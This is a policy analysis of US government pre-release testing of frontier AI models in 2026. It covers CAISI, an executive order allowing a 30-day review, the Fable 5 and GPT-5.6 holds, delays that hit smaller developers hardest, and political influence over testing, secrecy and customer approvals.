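Before a bank gives a new model access to its systems, its security staff need to know what the model could do if misused and how well its safeguards hold. Without an official result, they either investigate this themselves or rely on the developer's word. If they trust a federal test, they can skip part of their review and buy sooner. An insurer could use the same result to set a premium, and a procurement officer could make it a condition of purchase.

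OpenAI's blueprint would create some of this demand by law. It would bar federal agencies from using frontier systems on government-owned devices unless those systems have had a recognised safety evaluation, and from buying products that rely on unevaluated models for sensitive work. OpenAI has a commercial interest in these rules, because a developer with a completed evaluation could sell to the government while others waited for theirs.

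In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) makes the broader commercial case that being ahead technically will matter little if people and institutions do not trust AI enough to adopt it, and calls strong safeguards "part of the infrastructure required for widespread adoption". This is plausible, but it concerns what happens after launch. If customers adopt a model two months sooner because it passed a federal test, its time to market is unchanged, or longer if the test delayed its release, although the developer might still be better off overall.

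### What government testers can add

Microsoft's argument for its agreement with CAISI is mostly about expertise. According to Cybersecurity Dive, Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, wrote that companies could not carry out evaluations tied to national security and public safety on their own. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes the necessary knowledge as "uniquely held" by bodies such as CAISI and Britain's AISI and the agencies they work with. OpenAI's blueprint lists classified intelligence, weapons expertise and secure computing among the government's advantages.

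An intelligence agency may know, for example, which step in making a pathogen a hostile group has failed at. Evaluators can build a test around that step and tell the developer that its model gives too much help with a certain kind of task, without revealing how they know. The developer then strengthens the relevant safeguard. Testers who know what attackers can already do could also help developers find safeguards that are stricter than necessary, for instance by helping Anthropic decide which of Fable 5's refusals are unneeded.

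This would improve the product, but it would speed release only if it prevented a later dispute with officials. Fable 5 is a discouraging example, because the government tested its safeguards before launch and still forced it off the market three days after release. Classified knowledge is also hard to share. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an Institute for Security + Technology close reading of OpenAI's blueprint, Khan (2026) found that the clearances and data-sharing arrangements for such tests do not exist in usable form, and that creating them may be harder than gathering the intelligence.

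A central tester can also learn from comparing developers. Competitors do not normally share unreleased models with one another, but CAISI has agreements with five developers. If its evaluators find a new kind of jailbreak in one company's model, they can try it on the others, warn any developer whose model is vulnerable and write the defence into general guidance. They can spread a good testing method in the same way. Microsoft and NIST plan to develop shared datasets and procedures for probing how models fail, and Microsoft says it will look for ways to share what it learns. Anthropic promised in June to contribute evaluations, tools and best practices that the government could apply across the field.

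The comparison works only if developers trust the tester with their secrets. In the same article as Levy, Fritz Jean-Louis, a cybersecurity adviser at Info-Tech Research Group, welcomed CAISI's agreements and expected them to speed up standards development, but asked how they would protect intellectual property. Even a warning that names no company may reveal something about a competitor's model, because it could have come from only five developers.

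Better practice can delay a release, because a developer that learns of a new attack from CAISI has one more weakness to fix before launch. Supporters can reasonably answer that fixing the weakness then is better than fixing it after criminals have found it.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic asked for

Both companies objected to the government's handling of their releases in June and asked for more structured government involvement in future ones. On 26 June OpenAI said it was working with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases". Axios reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told staff that the limited launch was "not our preferred long term model" and that he wanted a more sustainable approach.

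OpenAI was objecting to case-by-case approval of its customers. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* reports that the company sent the government a list of customers and got feedback on it, and that its executives said they couldn't share details of how the White House was deciding. A company in that position can't tell customers when they will get the product or what would make approval more likely. Three weeks later Lehane concluded that developers needed "a consistent and repeatable approach" from both the states and the federal government.

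Anthropic objected to the standard for intervening. On 12 June it called for a statutory process for blocking releases that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and said the order against Fable 5 did not meet those principles. On 30 June it asked for rules that lawmakers would put into "strong regulation" and apply equally to all frontier developers. It later said that a shared severity scale for jailbreaks would let developers and governments discuss the risks "in consistent terms".

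The two companies disagree about how much power the tester should have. OpenAI's blueprint would make a CAISI evaluation mandatory for the most capable models once the centre had enough expertise and capacity, but CAISI could only recommend changes. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published eight days later, would let the government block models that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm. Anthropic is therefore willing to risk a longer delay than OpenAI is, provided it knows the rules beforehand.

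Officials did little in June to make the rules clear. When Fable 5 returned, Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. About a week later, a White House official insisted that OpenAI needed no permission to release GPT-5.6. Developers would understandably accept a more formal system if its requirements were clear.

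### What the argument depends on

A single testing centre saves time only if it has enough staff to handle the work. Five developers sharing an overworked centre could wait longer than if they used several separate testers. OpenAI wants Congress to make CAISI permanent, fund it properly and let it hire quickly, and Anthropic also urged the administration to keep investing in it in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*. The House draft released in June would give the centre $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). Khan thinks the main difficulty at that level of funding would be setting up classified facilities and paying experts whom industry also wants, since running the tests costs far less than training a model. The faster hiring that OpenAI wants would not close the gap between the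 centre's pay and industry's.

Unless the government publishes the test's criteria, developers cannot prepare during training and customers cannot tell what a pass means. The voluntary framework does not meet this condition because, as the Center for American Progress notes, the administration declined to publish it.

A developer can't enforce the executive order's 30-day limit. OpenAI wants a deadline in statute, with developers free to release without penalty if CAISI misses it. This would protect the timetable well. Khan objects that the system would then be weakest when CAISI was most overloaded, and suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic release. A developer that released only because CAISI ran out of time would also have no test result to show its customers.

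A federal test can speed release only if others accept its result. If states, foreign governments and large customers all repeat the test, the federal one is an extra step. The developers' own proposals limit how much others could rely on it. Anthropic (2026) wrote in its full framework that compliance with a federal regime should not by itself protect a company from liability under state law. It also wants any preemption of state law by federal law to be narrow. OpenAI favours broader preemption of state rules on frontier safety, but also opposes blanket protection from liability. These limits are sensible, since a model can pass a test and still cause harm, but they also give an insurer or a cautious bank a reason to keep doing its own checks.

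### The advantage to large developers

Some critics suspect that the biggest companies want federal testing because their smaller rivals couldn't afford it. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory tests in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted new accusations that the company was trying to lock in its dominance. If a test costs a developer $10 million in staff time and computing, that is 1% of a $1 billion research budget but 20% of a $50 million one. A month's delay can also hurt a company with one product more than a company with ten.

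Amodei answered that it depends on what the regulation contains. He said Anthropic tries hard to make proposals that slow frontier companies down and give smaller competitors an advantage, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). Anthropic's June proposal supports this, since it would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps), and only if the developer earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development. The $50 million company would be exempt however much computing it used. Representative Scott Franklin, another sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, likewise said that the bill covers only "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models. Lehane wrote that federal rules should not entrench incumbents.

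Such an exemption largely answers the complaint about cost, though it would also leave a dangerous model from a small company untested. It helps a growing company less. Khan compares OpenAI's proposed audits and evaluations to a "tollbooth" that a startup reaches just as it tries to join the frontier, and points out that the blueprint specifies neither the threshold nor who pays. These exemptions also don't apply to the current system, because the executive order designates models by their hacking ability, whatever the size of the company that made them.

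Besides having more money, frontier developers could gain an advantage by helping to write the test. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop some of its most important measurements with frontier developers, and Microsoft and Anthropic have offered to help with its methods. CAISI needs this help because much of the expertise is inside the companies. But a developer that helps write a test knows early what it will measure, and may steer it towards risks that its own models handle well. Khan proposes publishing the methods, having outsiders validate them and leaving the final wording to the public body. Publication would also give smaller companies the same chance to prepare as the developers that helped write the test.

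## The case that a federal checkpoint slows release

OpenAI and Anthropic wanted clearer rules for federal testing, but other critics expect any federal checkpoint to slow releases, however clear its rules. The best known is David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's AI adviser until March 2026 and still co-chairs his council of science and technology advisers. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves new medicines, and in June Sacks warned that "an FDA for AI" could lose America the race with China, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*.

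Kevin Hassett, who directs the White House's National Economic Council, had raised that idea in May, when he said that advanced models might have to be "proven safe" before release, as drugs are. Much of the free-market criticism from that month is a reply to Hassett, so it is about licensing and applies to the voluntary system only to the extent that the system works like a licence. Several of these critics support testing itself. For example, Castro (2026), in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, asked Congress to give CAISI more money.

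### The signing that Trump called off

Trump was due to sign the executive order on 21 May. *AI Governance by Phone Call*, by the legal scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), reports that he cancelled about three hours before the ceremony, when some of the invited executives were already flying to Washington. "I really thought that could have been a blocker," Trump said, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked* (2026). He added that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

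Sacks had called the president that morning. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies both build advanced models, had also spoken to Trump since the previous evening, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Sacks feared that voluntary vetting would act as a licence in practice and slow releases, and that a future administration could easily make it mandatory, according to Kahn's *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (2026), which cites Politico. Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) also reports a more mundane explanation, that several chief executives couldn't attend the ceremony.

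The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before release. Some in the industry wanted 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group. The order that Trump signed in private on 2 June allowed 30. BGR found only one other notable change, which added the commerce secretary to the officials the agencies must consult. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reported that Sacks had pushed for the clause ruling out mandatory licensing, but Frazier and Rozenshtein had already quoted that clause from the leaked draft that Trump refused to sign.

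Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, concluded that Sacks had won the battle over timing but "lost the war". Sacks called the shorter, 30-day review period a "game changer" because developers could comply "without delaying new model releases", according to MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'* (2026). That may be true, but only if developers have a month of other work while the government tests.

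### What a hold costs when models change every few months

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who was about to join OpenAI, wrote in *What Should Be Done* that a delay of a few weeks matters because a developer earns back much of a model's training cost in the first few months after release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink.

If a developer has a new flagship ready every 90 days and releases each one immediately, each is its newest model for 90 days. If officials held one model for 13 days, the length of GPT-5.6's limited launch, and its successor came out on time, the held model would be the newest for 77 days, or 14% less time. A 30-day hold would remove a third of the 90 days, and a 90-day hold would remove all of them.

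Many developers now release models faster than this. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) cites a tracker in which the median gap between a leading developer's frontier releases was 49 days in early 2026, down from about 170 in 2023.

| Time between flagships | Share lost to a 13-day hold | Share lost to a 30-day hold | Share lost to a 90-day hold |
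|---|---|---|---|
| 170 days (2023 median) | 8% | 18% | 53% |
| 90 days (worked example) | 14% | 33% | 100% |
| 49 days (early 2026 median) | 27% | 61% | All; the successor is ready first |

These shares are upper limits for most developers. If officials hold every model for 30 days, each successor is delayed too, so the whole schedule moves back a month but each model still gets its full time as its developer's newest. The developer loses the full third only if its next model isn't held, or if a competitor's model isn't held and takes the held model's customers. Existing customers also keep paying for the old model during the hold, so the developer loses only the extra revenue the new one would have brought in.

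If a review runs while the developer is preparing for launch, it delays release only by the time it takes beyond that preparation. A 30-day review adds no delay if the developer has 30 days of safeguard testing and other preparation left, but adds 20 days if only 10 remain. Any stage reserved for trusted partners adds further delay, unless the developer would have run one anyway. A flaw that takes longer to fix than the remaining preparation also adds delay.

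The review also has to start on time. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, pointed out that the order gives officials no firm deadline for deciding whether a model is covered or for giving their views on trusted partners. Officials also prefer to test nearly finished models, which makes it harder for the review to overlap with the developer's own work before release. Early access does not guarantee a broad release either, since GPT-5.6 had a limited launch despite a month of previews with the government.

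Developers find it harder to plan around an unpredictable wait than one of known length, and the unpredictability worried investors in June. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios that he supported clear regulation but that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target" (*AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, 2026).

### Blame for harm and blame for delay

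Critics also argue that officials will use whatever time they have, and then ask for more. Congress will ask why if an official clears a model and criminals use it to shut down a hospital, but if the official holds the model for a month, nobody can name the people it would have helped. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay in Chilson's newsletter, calls the deaths caused by slow drug approvals an "invisible graveyard". Ross Marchand of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, in the Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (2026), quotes an older argument that a fearful drug regulator demands unnecessary tests "to provide himself with cover should anything go wrong."

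Ball thought the lack of a safety standard made this worse, because officials with no standard to point to would refuse every request to release a model to the public. His prediction, made in late June, was wrong. Both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 were on general sale by 9 July, although officials had published no standard.

One reason may be that delay is much easier to see in AI than in medicine. Patients may never hear of a drug that is stuck in review, but every OpenAI customer knew about GPT-5.6. The companies that lose money can also call the White House, as the cancelled signing showed. Delay still harms less noticeable groups, such as a small hospital that would have used a better model to find security flaws in its own network, but they benefit when OpenAI complains.

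The Fable 5 order fits the theory better. Officials acted only against the model named in a report and left comparable models alone. An official is more likely to be blamed for ignoring a report than for failing to act against a product nobody has complained about.

Developers have their own bias towards early release, because they keep the revenue while strangers bear much of the damage if the model helps an attacker. Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, argues that reputation and commercial interest already make developers careful, and points out that Anthropic held back Mythos in April without a government mandate. OpenAI's later decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is further evidence for this. But two decisions by market leaders are weak evidence of what a company would do if it were falling behind.

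### Requests that are hard to refuse

The order lets developers decline testing, but few observers expected any to do so. In *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, called it a licensing requirement in all but name. He wrote that a company could refuse, but "good luck dealing with the consequences if you tell the President no."

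Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the result "a licensing system in disguise" and argues that it is worse than an open one such as the FDA's, which at least has established procedures and requires technical reasons. Londoño also thinks the Fable 5 case shows that companies which skip the tests will probably face retaliation, but it doesn't, because Anthropic had let the government test Fable 5 before launch. The case shows that taking part gave Anthropic no protection, which is arguably more worrying for developers.

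There is better evidence of pressure from before the order. Insurance Journal reported that by May, White House officials had already rejected Anthropic's plan to give Mythos to several dozen more organisations, which counts against the idea that the order created the problem. Chilson conceded that the order might improve on an informal approach that was already open to arbitrary use. Frazier and Rozenshtein went further, arguing that without a settled process, the White House would respond to the first real scare with improvised and excessive measures. The Fable 5 order came 17 days after they published this, before officials had finished the framework.

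Over time, a voluntary test could become compulsory without anyone ordering it. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned that when most of an industry joins a voluntary framework, the framework tends to become a standard of care, which is used to judge whether a company behaved responsibly. A developer that stayed out would then face informal pressure and damage to its reputation. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics said that a review with classified benchmarks was "exactly the sort of thing that can grow teeth later", according to the center's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026).

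### Competitors that do not wait

Sacks put America's lead over China at six to nine months and said, "so really, every month counts." On 16 June, while Fable 5 was off the market, China's Z.ai released GLM-5.2. A month later the Chinese model Kimi K3 beat leading American systems on several benchmarks, and Sacks cited the result to argue for a hands-off policy, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026).

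Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's security chief and now at the AI security start-up Corridor, made the most detailed version of this case. Nearly 150 security leaders signed the open letter he organised against the Fable 5 order, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signatories complained that the government had taken the best models from defenders and "risked America's AI leadership without any real risk to justify it", as quoted in The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers*. Stamos told reporters that if the administration wanted to beat China, this was "about the dumbest thing they could possibly do", according to O'Brien's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

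Stamos expected the damage to come from customers losing trust. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*, he cited a warning from Niels Provos, a former Google security engineer, that companies would now want an open-weight model as a backup because the US government could switch off an American one. Hardly anyone depended on Fable 5 because it had been out for only a few days. Stamos said that if the government had withdrawn Opus 4.8 instead, systems would have failed around the world. He still wanted regulation, but through written rules enforced only against a model's ability to build complete working attacks.

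The loss of trust is a more convincing harm than the loss of technical lead. A 30-day hold is 11% to 17% of a lead of six to nine months, but it delays customers rather than research, because the developer already has the model and can carry on training the next one. If every release is a month late, American customers stay a month behind where they would have been, and the gap doesn't grow. A hold would slow research if it cut the revenue that pays for new models, or if the framework's limits on employees' access kept the developer's own staff from using the held model. Kimi K3 is evidence that the lead is short, but the two holds before it each lasted under three weeks and came too close to its release to explain much of China's progress.

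Foreign models also limit what a hold can achieve. Castro argues that restrictions on American companies would do little to stop determined attackers, who could download similarly capable models from abroad. This is a strong objection to a permanent restriction, but a weaker one to a short restriction meant to give defenders a head start, which is useful because attackers will get the capability later.

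### How ordinary models could come to need review

Sacks said the order was meant only for models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", such as Mythos, and not for updates such as Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8. Mowshowitz read the order differently, and its text does not exempt such updates.

Even a threshold that starts high can end up covering ordinary models. Ball points out that developers need less computing power each year to reach a given capability, including that of Mythos. If officials had set the threshold at the level of Mythos Preview in April, it would have covered only that model. By late June, according to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol was already close to that level on one benchmark. A year or two later, cheap models from small companies might pass the same threshold, and each would face a review designed for the most dangerous model in the world.

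Agencies could prevent this by raising the threshold as defences improve, and the order's instruction to "maintain" the benchmark leaves room for that. But the official who raises it takes the blame if a model just below the new line causes harm, so the incentive problem returns. A threshold that moves with the frontier would spare small companies' older-style models but require a review of nearly every new flagship, even one only slightly better than the last. The current threshold may work this way. The Center for American Progress quotes a description of covered models as general-purpose systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models," and "today's" could mean the day of each release. Officials have not published a list of covered models, so outsiders cannot tell whether the system's reach has grown, though GPT-5.6's limited launch also held back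 its cheaper versions.

### Whether the delay is worth its price

Some supporters of testing accept most of this argument. Frazier and Rozenshtein conceded that a developer that took part in the proposed 90-day review would ship later than one that didn't, but thought the costs "worth bearing" given the threat of cyberattacks. Mowshowitz welcomed the cut to 30 days, because 90 days was longer than a product cycle, and called the risk of harmful interference "the price" of doing something rather than nothing. Others want the order to go further. Just Security's *What Trump AI EO Got Right* names the lack of a mandatory review as the order's main flaw, and the Brennan Center doubts that 30 days is enough to settle disagreements about a model's flaws and make fixes.

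The argument for holding a release depends on how much damage the hold could prevent. Suppose a hold costs the developer and its customers $10 million a day. A 30-day hold then costs $300 million and is worth it if it has a 1% chance of preventing an attack that would do more than $30 billion of damage. With a one-in-10,000 chance, the attack would have to do more than $3 trillion. Neither side has published good estimates of these numbers. But a hold in which nobody learns or fixes anything only postpones the attack, so its chance of preventing one is close to zero.

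Mythos is the best example of a useful delay. While Anthropic restricted the model to selected partners, Mozilla used it to fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, and Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high-severity or critical, according to R&D World. Attackers who later get a similar model will find those flaws already fixed. But the delay was useful because outside defenders had the model. Under the executive order, the government can have sole access to a model for up to 30 days before outside defenders get it. Mowshowitz worried that this could shut out Google's and Microsoft's security teams, as well as independent evaluators such as METR. Defenders gain nothing from that period unless the agencies look for software flaws themselves or improve the model's safeguards.

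Ball asked what the intelligence agencies were going to do in 30 days "to make the models safer". The known safety changes from the June holds are modest. Fable 5 came back with one new classifier, and OpenAI has not publicly credited any improvement in GPT-5.6 to the government's tests.

Delay can also keep developers from learning which safeguards are too strict and which are too weak. Ball argues that they need large-scale use by real customers to find out. Helen Toner, interim head of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said in comments quoted by Encode that many of the most worrying risks come from how companies use models internally. Barriers to release would not reduce those risks, she argued, and would lengthen the time in which a company has an advanced model that independent experts cannot examine.

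## The case that politics distorts government testing

Ball, Sacks and the other critics of delay would distrust a federal checkpoint under any president. Others want the government to test frontier models but doubt that this administration will judge them on the evidence. Levy hinted at this problem in May when he mentioned the "political overtones" of the government's partnerships with AI companies. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, gives the fullest version of this argument.

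Politics distorts testing when a test result, a release date or a decision about access depends on something other than the model's risk, such as the developer's quarrel with the president. Elected officials may still direct the work. A president can tell evaluators to look at hacking before bioweapons, choose a cautious or lax threshold, or move the testing to another agency, and voters can judge the outcome. Cutting the review from 90 days to 30 was a decision of this kind. Officials may also weigh a model's risk against the race with China, provided they do so for every company.

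One way to check whether politics distorted a decision is to imagine the same model, with the same safeguards and protection against theft, coming from a different developer. If officials would have treated it differently, politics distorted the decision. This doesn't settle whether the decision was correct, because officials with a grudge can hold back a model that really is dangerous, and officials without one can misread a jailbreak report.

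### CAISI's directors

In April 2026 the administration hired Collin Burns, a former researcher at both OpenAI and Anthropic, to run CAISI, and pushed him out after four days. Burns had moved across the country and given up Anthropic equity to take the job. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* cites a Washington Post report that White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the administration.

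Such an appointment raises a legitimate concern, because a tester's loyalties to a company whose models it examines can remain after the shares are sold. But the reported worry was only about Anthropic, even though Burns had also worked for OpenAI. If the Post's sources were right, one company's dispute with the administration helped decide who ran the office that tests all the leading developers. This is the clearest sign of political influence on the testing system in 2026, though it concerns an appointment rather than a particular test.

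Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, is a weaker example. *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Fall ran the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He resigned in July after three months, and *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned* (Collins, 2026) reports no stated reason. The head of NIST has since also served as CAISI's acting director.

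Turnover like this can slow testing even if nobody interferes with the results. An acting director who also runs another agency is poorly placed to promise a developer a date, or to resist a White House office that wants to change one.

### Money and the line to the White House

CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. OpenAI spent 700,000 GPU hours searching GPT-5.6 for universal jailbreaks, which at an assumed price of $3 per hour would cost $2.1 million, about a fifth of CAISI's annual budget.

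A small budget can bias a testing centre as well as weaken it. A centre that can afford to test only a few models thoroughly will miss problems in every developer's models. It also has to choose which models to examine closely, and it depends on developers for computing power, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with them. CAISI lacks permanent legal standing, and its staff know that officials who dislike a finding could let the centre shrink or disappear.

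In November two former government officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's leaders to report informally to one of its offices. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff and did not publicly identify the office. Critics of the arrangement fear that officials might alter or suppress the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Neither former official is reported to have described such a case.

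Others told the Associated Press that moving closer to Trump could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. That is quite possible. The centre has $10 million and no permanent director, so it has little to lose from a president's attention, and a White House instruction could get it cooperation that a small Commerce Department unit can't get on its own. Britain's AISI is also part of a government department and answers to ministers.

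The informality of the reporting line is harder to defend. A formal line would at least establish who may see a draft result, who may ask for changes and who is responsible for the final version. With an informal one, a White House official can discourage a finding by phone, and CAISI still takes the blame for the test. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

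### The end of public reports

In June administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while they put Trump's order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, drawing on reporting by The Wall Street Journal, names the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, as one of the officials. CAISI could still test models and share results inside the government.

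Security concerns could plausibly explain a short pause in publication. The order called for a classified benchmark, and officials needed to decide how much CAISI could publish about hacking tests without revealing the benchmark. But the framework was complete by the start of August, and ABC News reported in November that CAISI had still not resumed publication.

Rivalry between departments may explain more than any wish to hide a particular result. The Journal's sources described Trump's order as a win for Cairncross and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and some officials complained that it gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A month later the White House launched GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws, and did not name CAISI among the participating federal bodies. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston told the Journal that carrying out Trump's AI agenda was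 "a whole-of-government effort".

Members of both parties objected to the pause. In late June Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to let CAISI publish again "to the extent possible". Budd's argument was about competition with China (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He pointed out that CAISI had reported serious security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and that American businesses could use those findings to avoid unsafe products.

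Published results also protect developers from unequal treatment. If CAISI had published how well Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 resisted jailbreaks, Anthropic could have compared the two and asked why officials treated its model more harshly. The British results for GPT-5.6 allow part of that comparison, but only because AISI and OpenAI made them public.

### The withheld records

On 7 August, the non-profit Protect Democracy used the Freedom of Information Act to ask four agencies for the voluntary framework, and on 1 September it sued. Its *Complaint* (2026) quotes a White House official who conceded in August that the framework was unclassified but added, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone."

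The government did release 132 pages in mid-September, and Protect Democracy shared them with the AI critic Gary Marcus. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) has the subtitle "Very partly". Protect Democracy then narrowed its request. On 30 October Cairncross's office replied that it had found 30 relevant records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none of them. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite a September agreement between the two sides.

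The government had to list what it was withholding, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the list:

| Records withheld | Pages | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| The framework itself, dated 31 July | 7 | National security; cybersecurity information-sharing law; internal deliberation and privilege |
| A draft executive order of 24 May, with discussion of legal authority | 7 | Internal deliberation and privilege |
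| 28 messages to AI developers identifying cleared trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security; cybersecurity information-sharing law; confidential business information |

The national-security exemption covers only properly classified information, so it is hard to apply to a document that an official had called unclassified. Officials may have classified it afterwards, or may be classifying parts of it. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these grounds by 6 November.

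The administration's general defence is that national security requires secrecy and the framework is still changing, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026). Secrecy is easy to justify for the test itself, because a hostile government could learn from the questions what American agencies fear most. Protect Democracy wants the procedure, the terms of participation, the names of participants and the criteria for access, and says it isn't asking for the classified benchmark or the thresholds.

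Neil Chilson makes the same distinction as Protect Democracy, though his free-market objections to federal review otherwise have little in common with that group's. He allowed that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but told The Daily Signal, "There is no good reason to hide how the program works." It is harder to decide whether to publish the names of organisations with early access, because thieves could use a list of hospitals and utilities that have a powerful hacking model to work out where to steal it. Officials could keep that list secret and still publish the rules they used to draw it up.

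### Approving customers one by one

When OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to about 20 approved customers in June, Representative Lori Trahan objected that the administration was deciding access company by company. In a statement that O'Brien quotes, she complained that no law, process or oversight governed the choice, only "appointees in Washington deciding who's in and who's out."

The practice had spread by July, when *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported, citing CNBC, that Anthropic and OpenAI needed government approval for the partner lists of their programmes for cyber defenders, Project Glasswing and Daybreak. The companies had previously chosen the partners themselves.

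The White House replied that companies alone decide on their releases, but this is hard to reconcile with the withheld messages. Bot Mutiny reports that the government described the messages as emails and one Commerce Department letter, and said they identified the partners "cleared" for early access to a covered model.

The 28 messages span 84 days, and the last came ten weeks after GPT-5.6 went on general sale. Officials therefore kept clearing partners well after the June emergency, and after they had finished the framework.

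Case-by-case approval doesn't have to be political. The same model is more dangerous with some users than others, and an official may sensibly prefer a large bank with a good security team to an unknown company. But outsiders can't distinguish this from favouritism without knowing the criteria or the applicants' names. Suppose officials had approved 18 of 20 hospitals whose owners donated to the president's party and 9 of 20 similar hospitals whose owners did not. That gap would be hard to explain by risk. Because the records are withheld, nobody outside the government can check for such a gap, and a rejected company can't tell whether it failed on security or something else.

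The Center for American Progress imagines the administration giving the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election while refusing it to the Democrats, or secretly demanding changes to a model's answers about politics as a condition of release. On the second, it points to Trump's earlier executive order against "woke AI". It has no evidence that either has happened. The examples are still a useful test of the rules, and the newer executive order fails it because nothing in Section 3 would make officials disclose such choices.

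A less dramatic danger is that developers will avoid criticising officials who control their customer lists. There is little sign of this so far, as OpenAI and Anthropic both complained publicly in June and officials kept negotiating with them.

### The motive behind the Fable 5 order

Suspicion of the Fable 5 order starts with Anthropic's conflict with the Pentagon. According to Gizmodo, the company had refused to let the military use its models for "any lawful purpose" and would not lower its guardrails on autonomous weapons. In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label normally meant for suppliers that an adversary could use to sabotage military systems. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's Claude models. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge called the designation "Orwellian", according to Tom's Hardware. The litigation was ongoing in late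 June.

The Commerce Department issued its export-control order during this dispute and, according to Protect Democracy, gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. The group argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) that an administration which had already punished an AI company for limiting the use of its technology shouldn't get the benefit of the doubt.

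Alex Stamos reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research on Fable 5 and found no risk beyond those posed by other publicly available models, including Chinese ones. He told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" believed the order had a factual basis. Anthropic's own tests of rival models support his finding. But a weak factual basis is only indirect evidence of a grudge. Officials who were frightened, had no scale for judging jailbreaks, and had a report from a respected company could have made the same mistake about a developer they liked.

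Amazon's part in the affair also counts against a purely political explanation. The government did not have to invent the jailbreak, and Amazon, which O'Brien describes as Anthropic's primary cloud computing backer, stood to lose money if Anthropic's product failed. Amazon also builds competing models, but a company hoping to damage a rival would usually choose one in which it had less invested. Amrith Ramkumar, who covered the story for The Wall Street Journal, told PBS that officials were specifically concerned about how users could prompt the model.

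Politics could still have influenced what officials did after the report arrived. They had to choose between phoning Anthropic to ask for a fix and ordering the model off the market by Friday evening. A company on better terms with the White House might have been asked for a fix instead. The severity of the response is therefore better evidence for the critics than the fact that officials responded at all.

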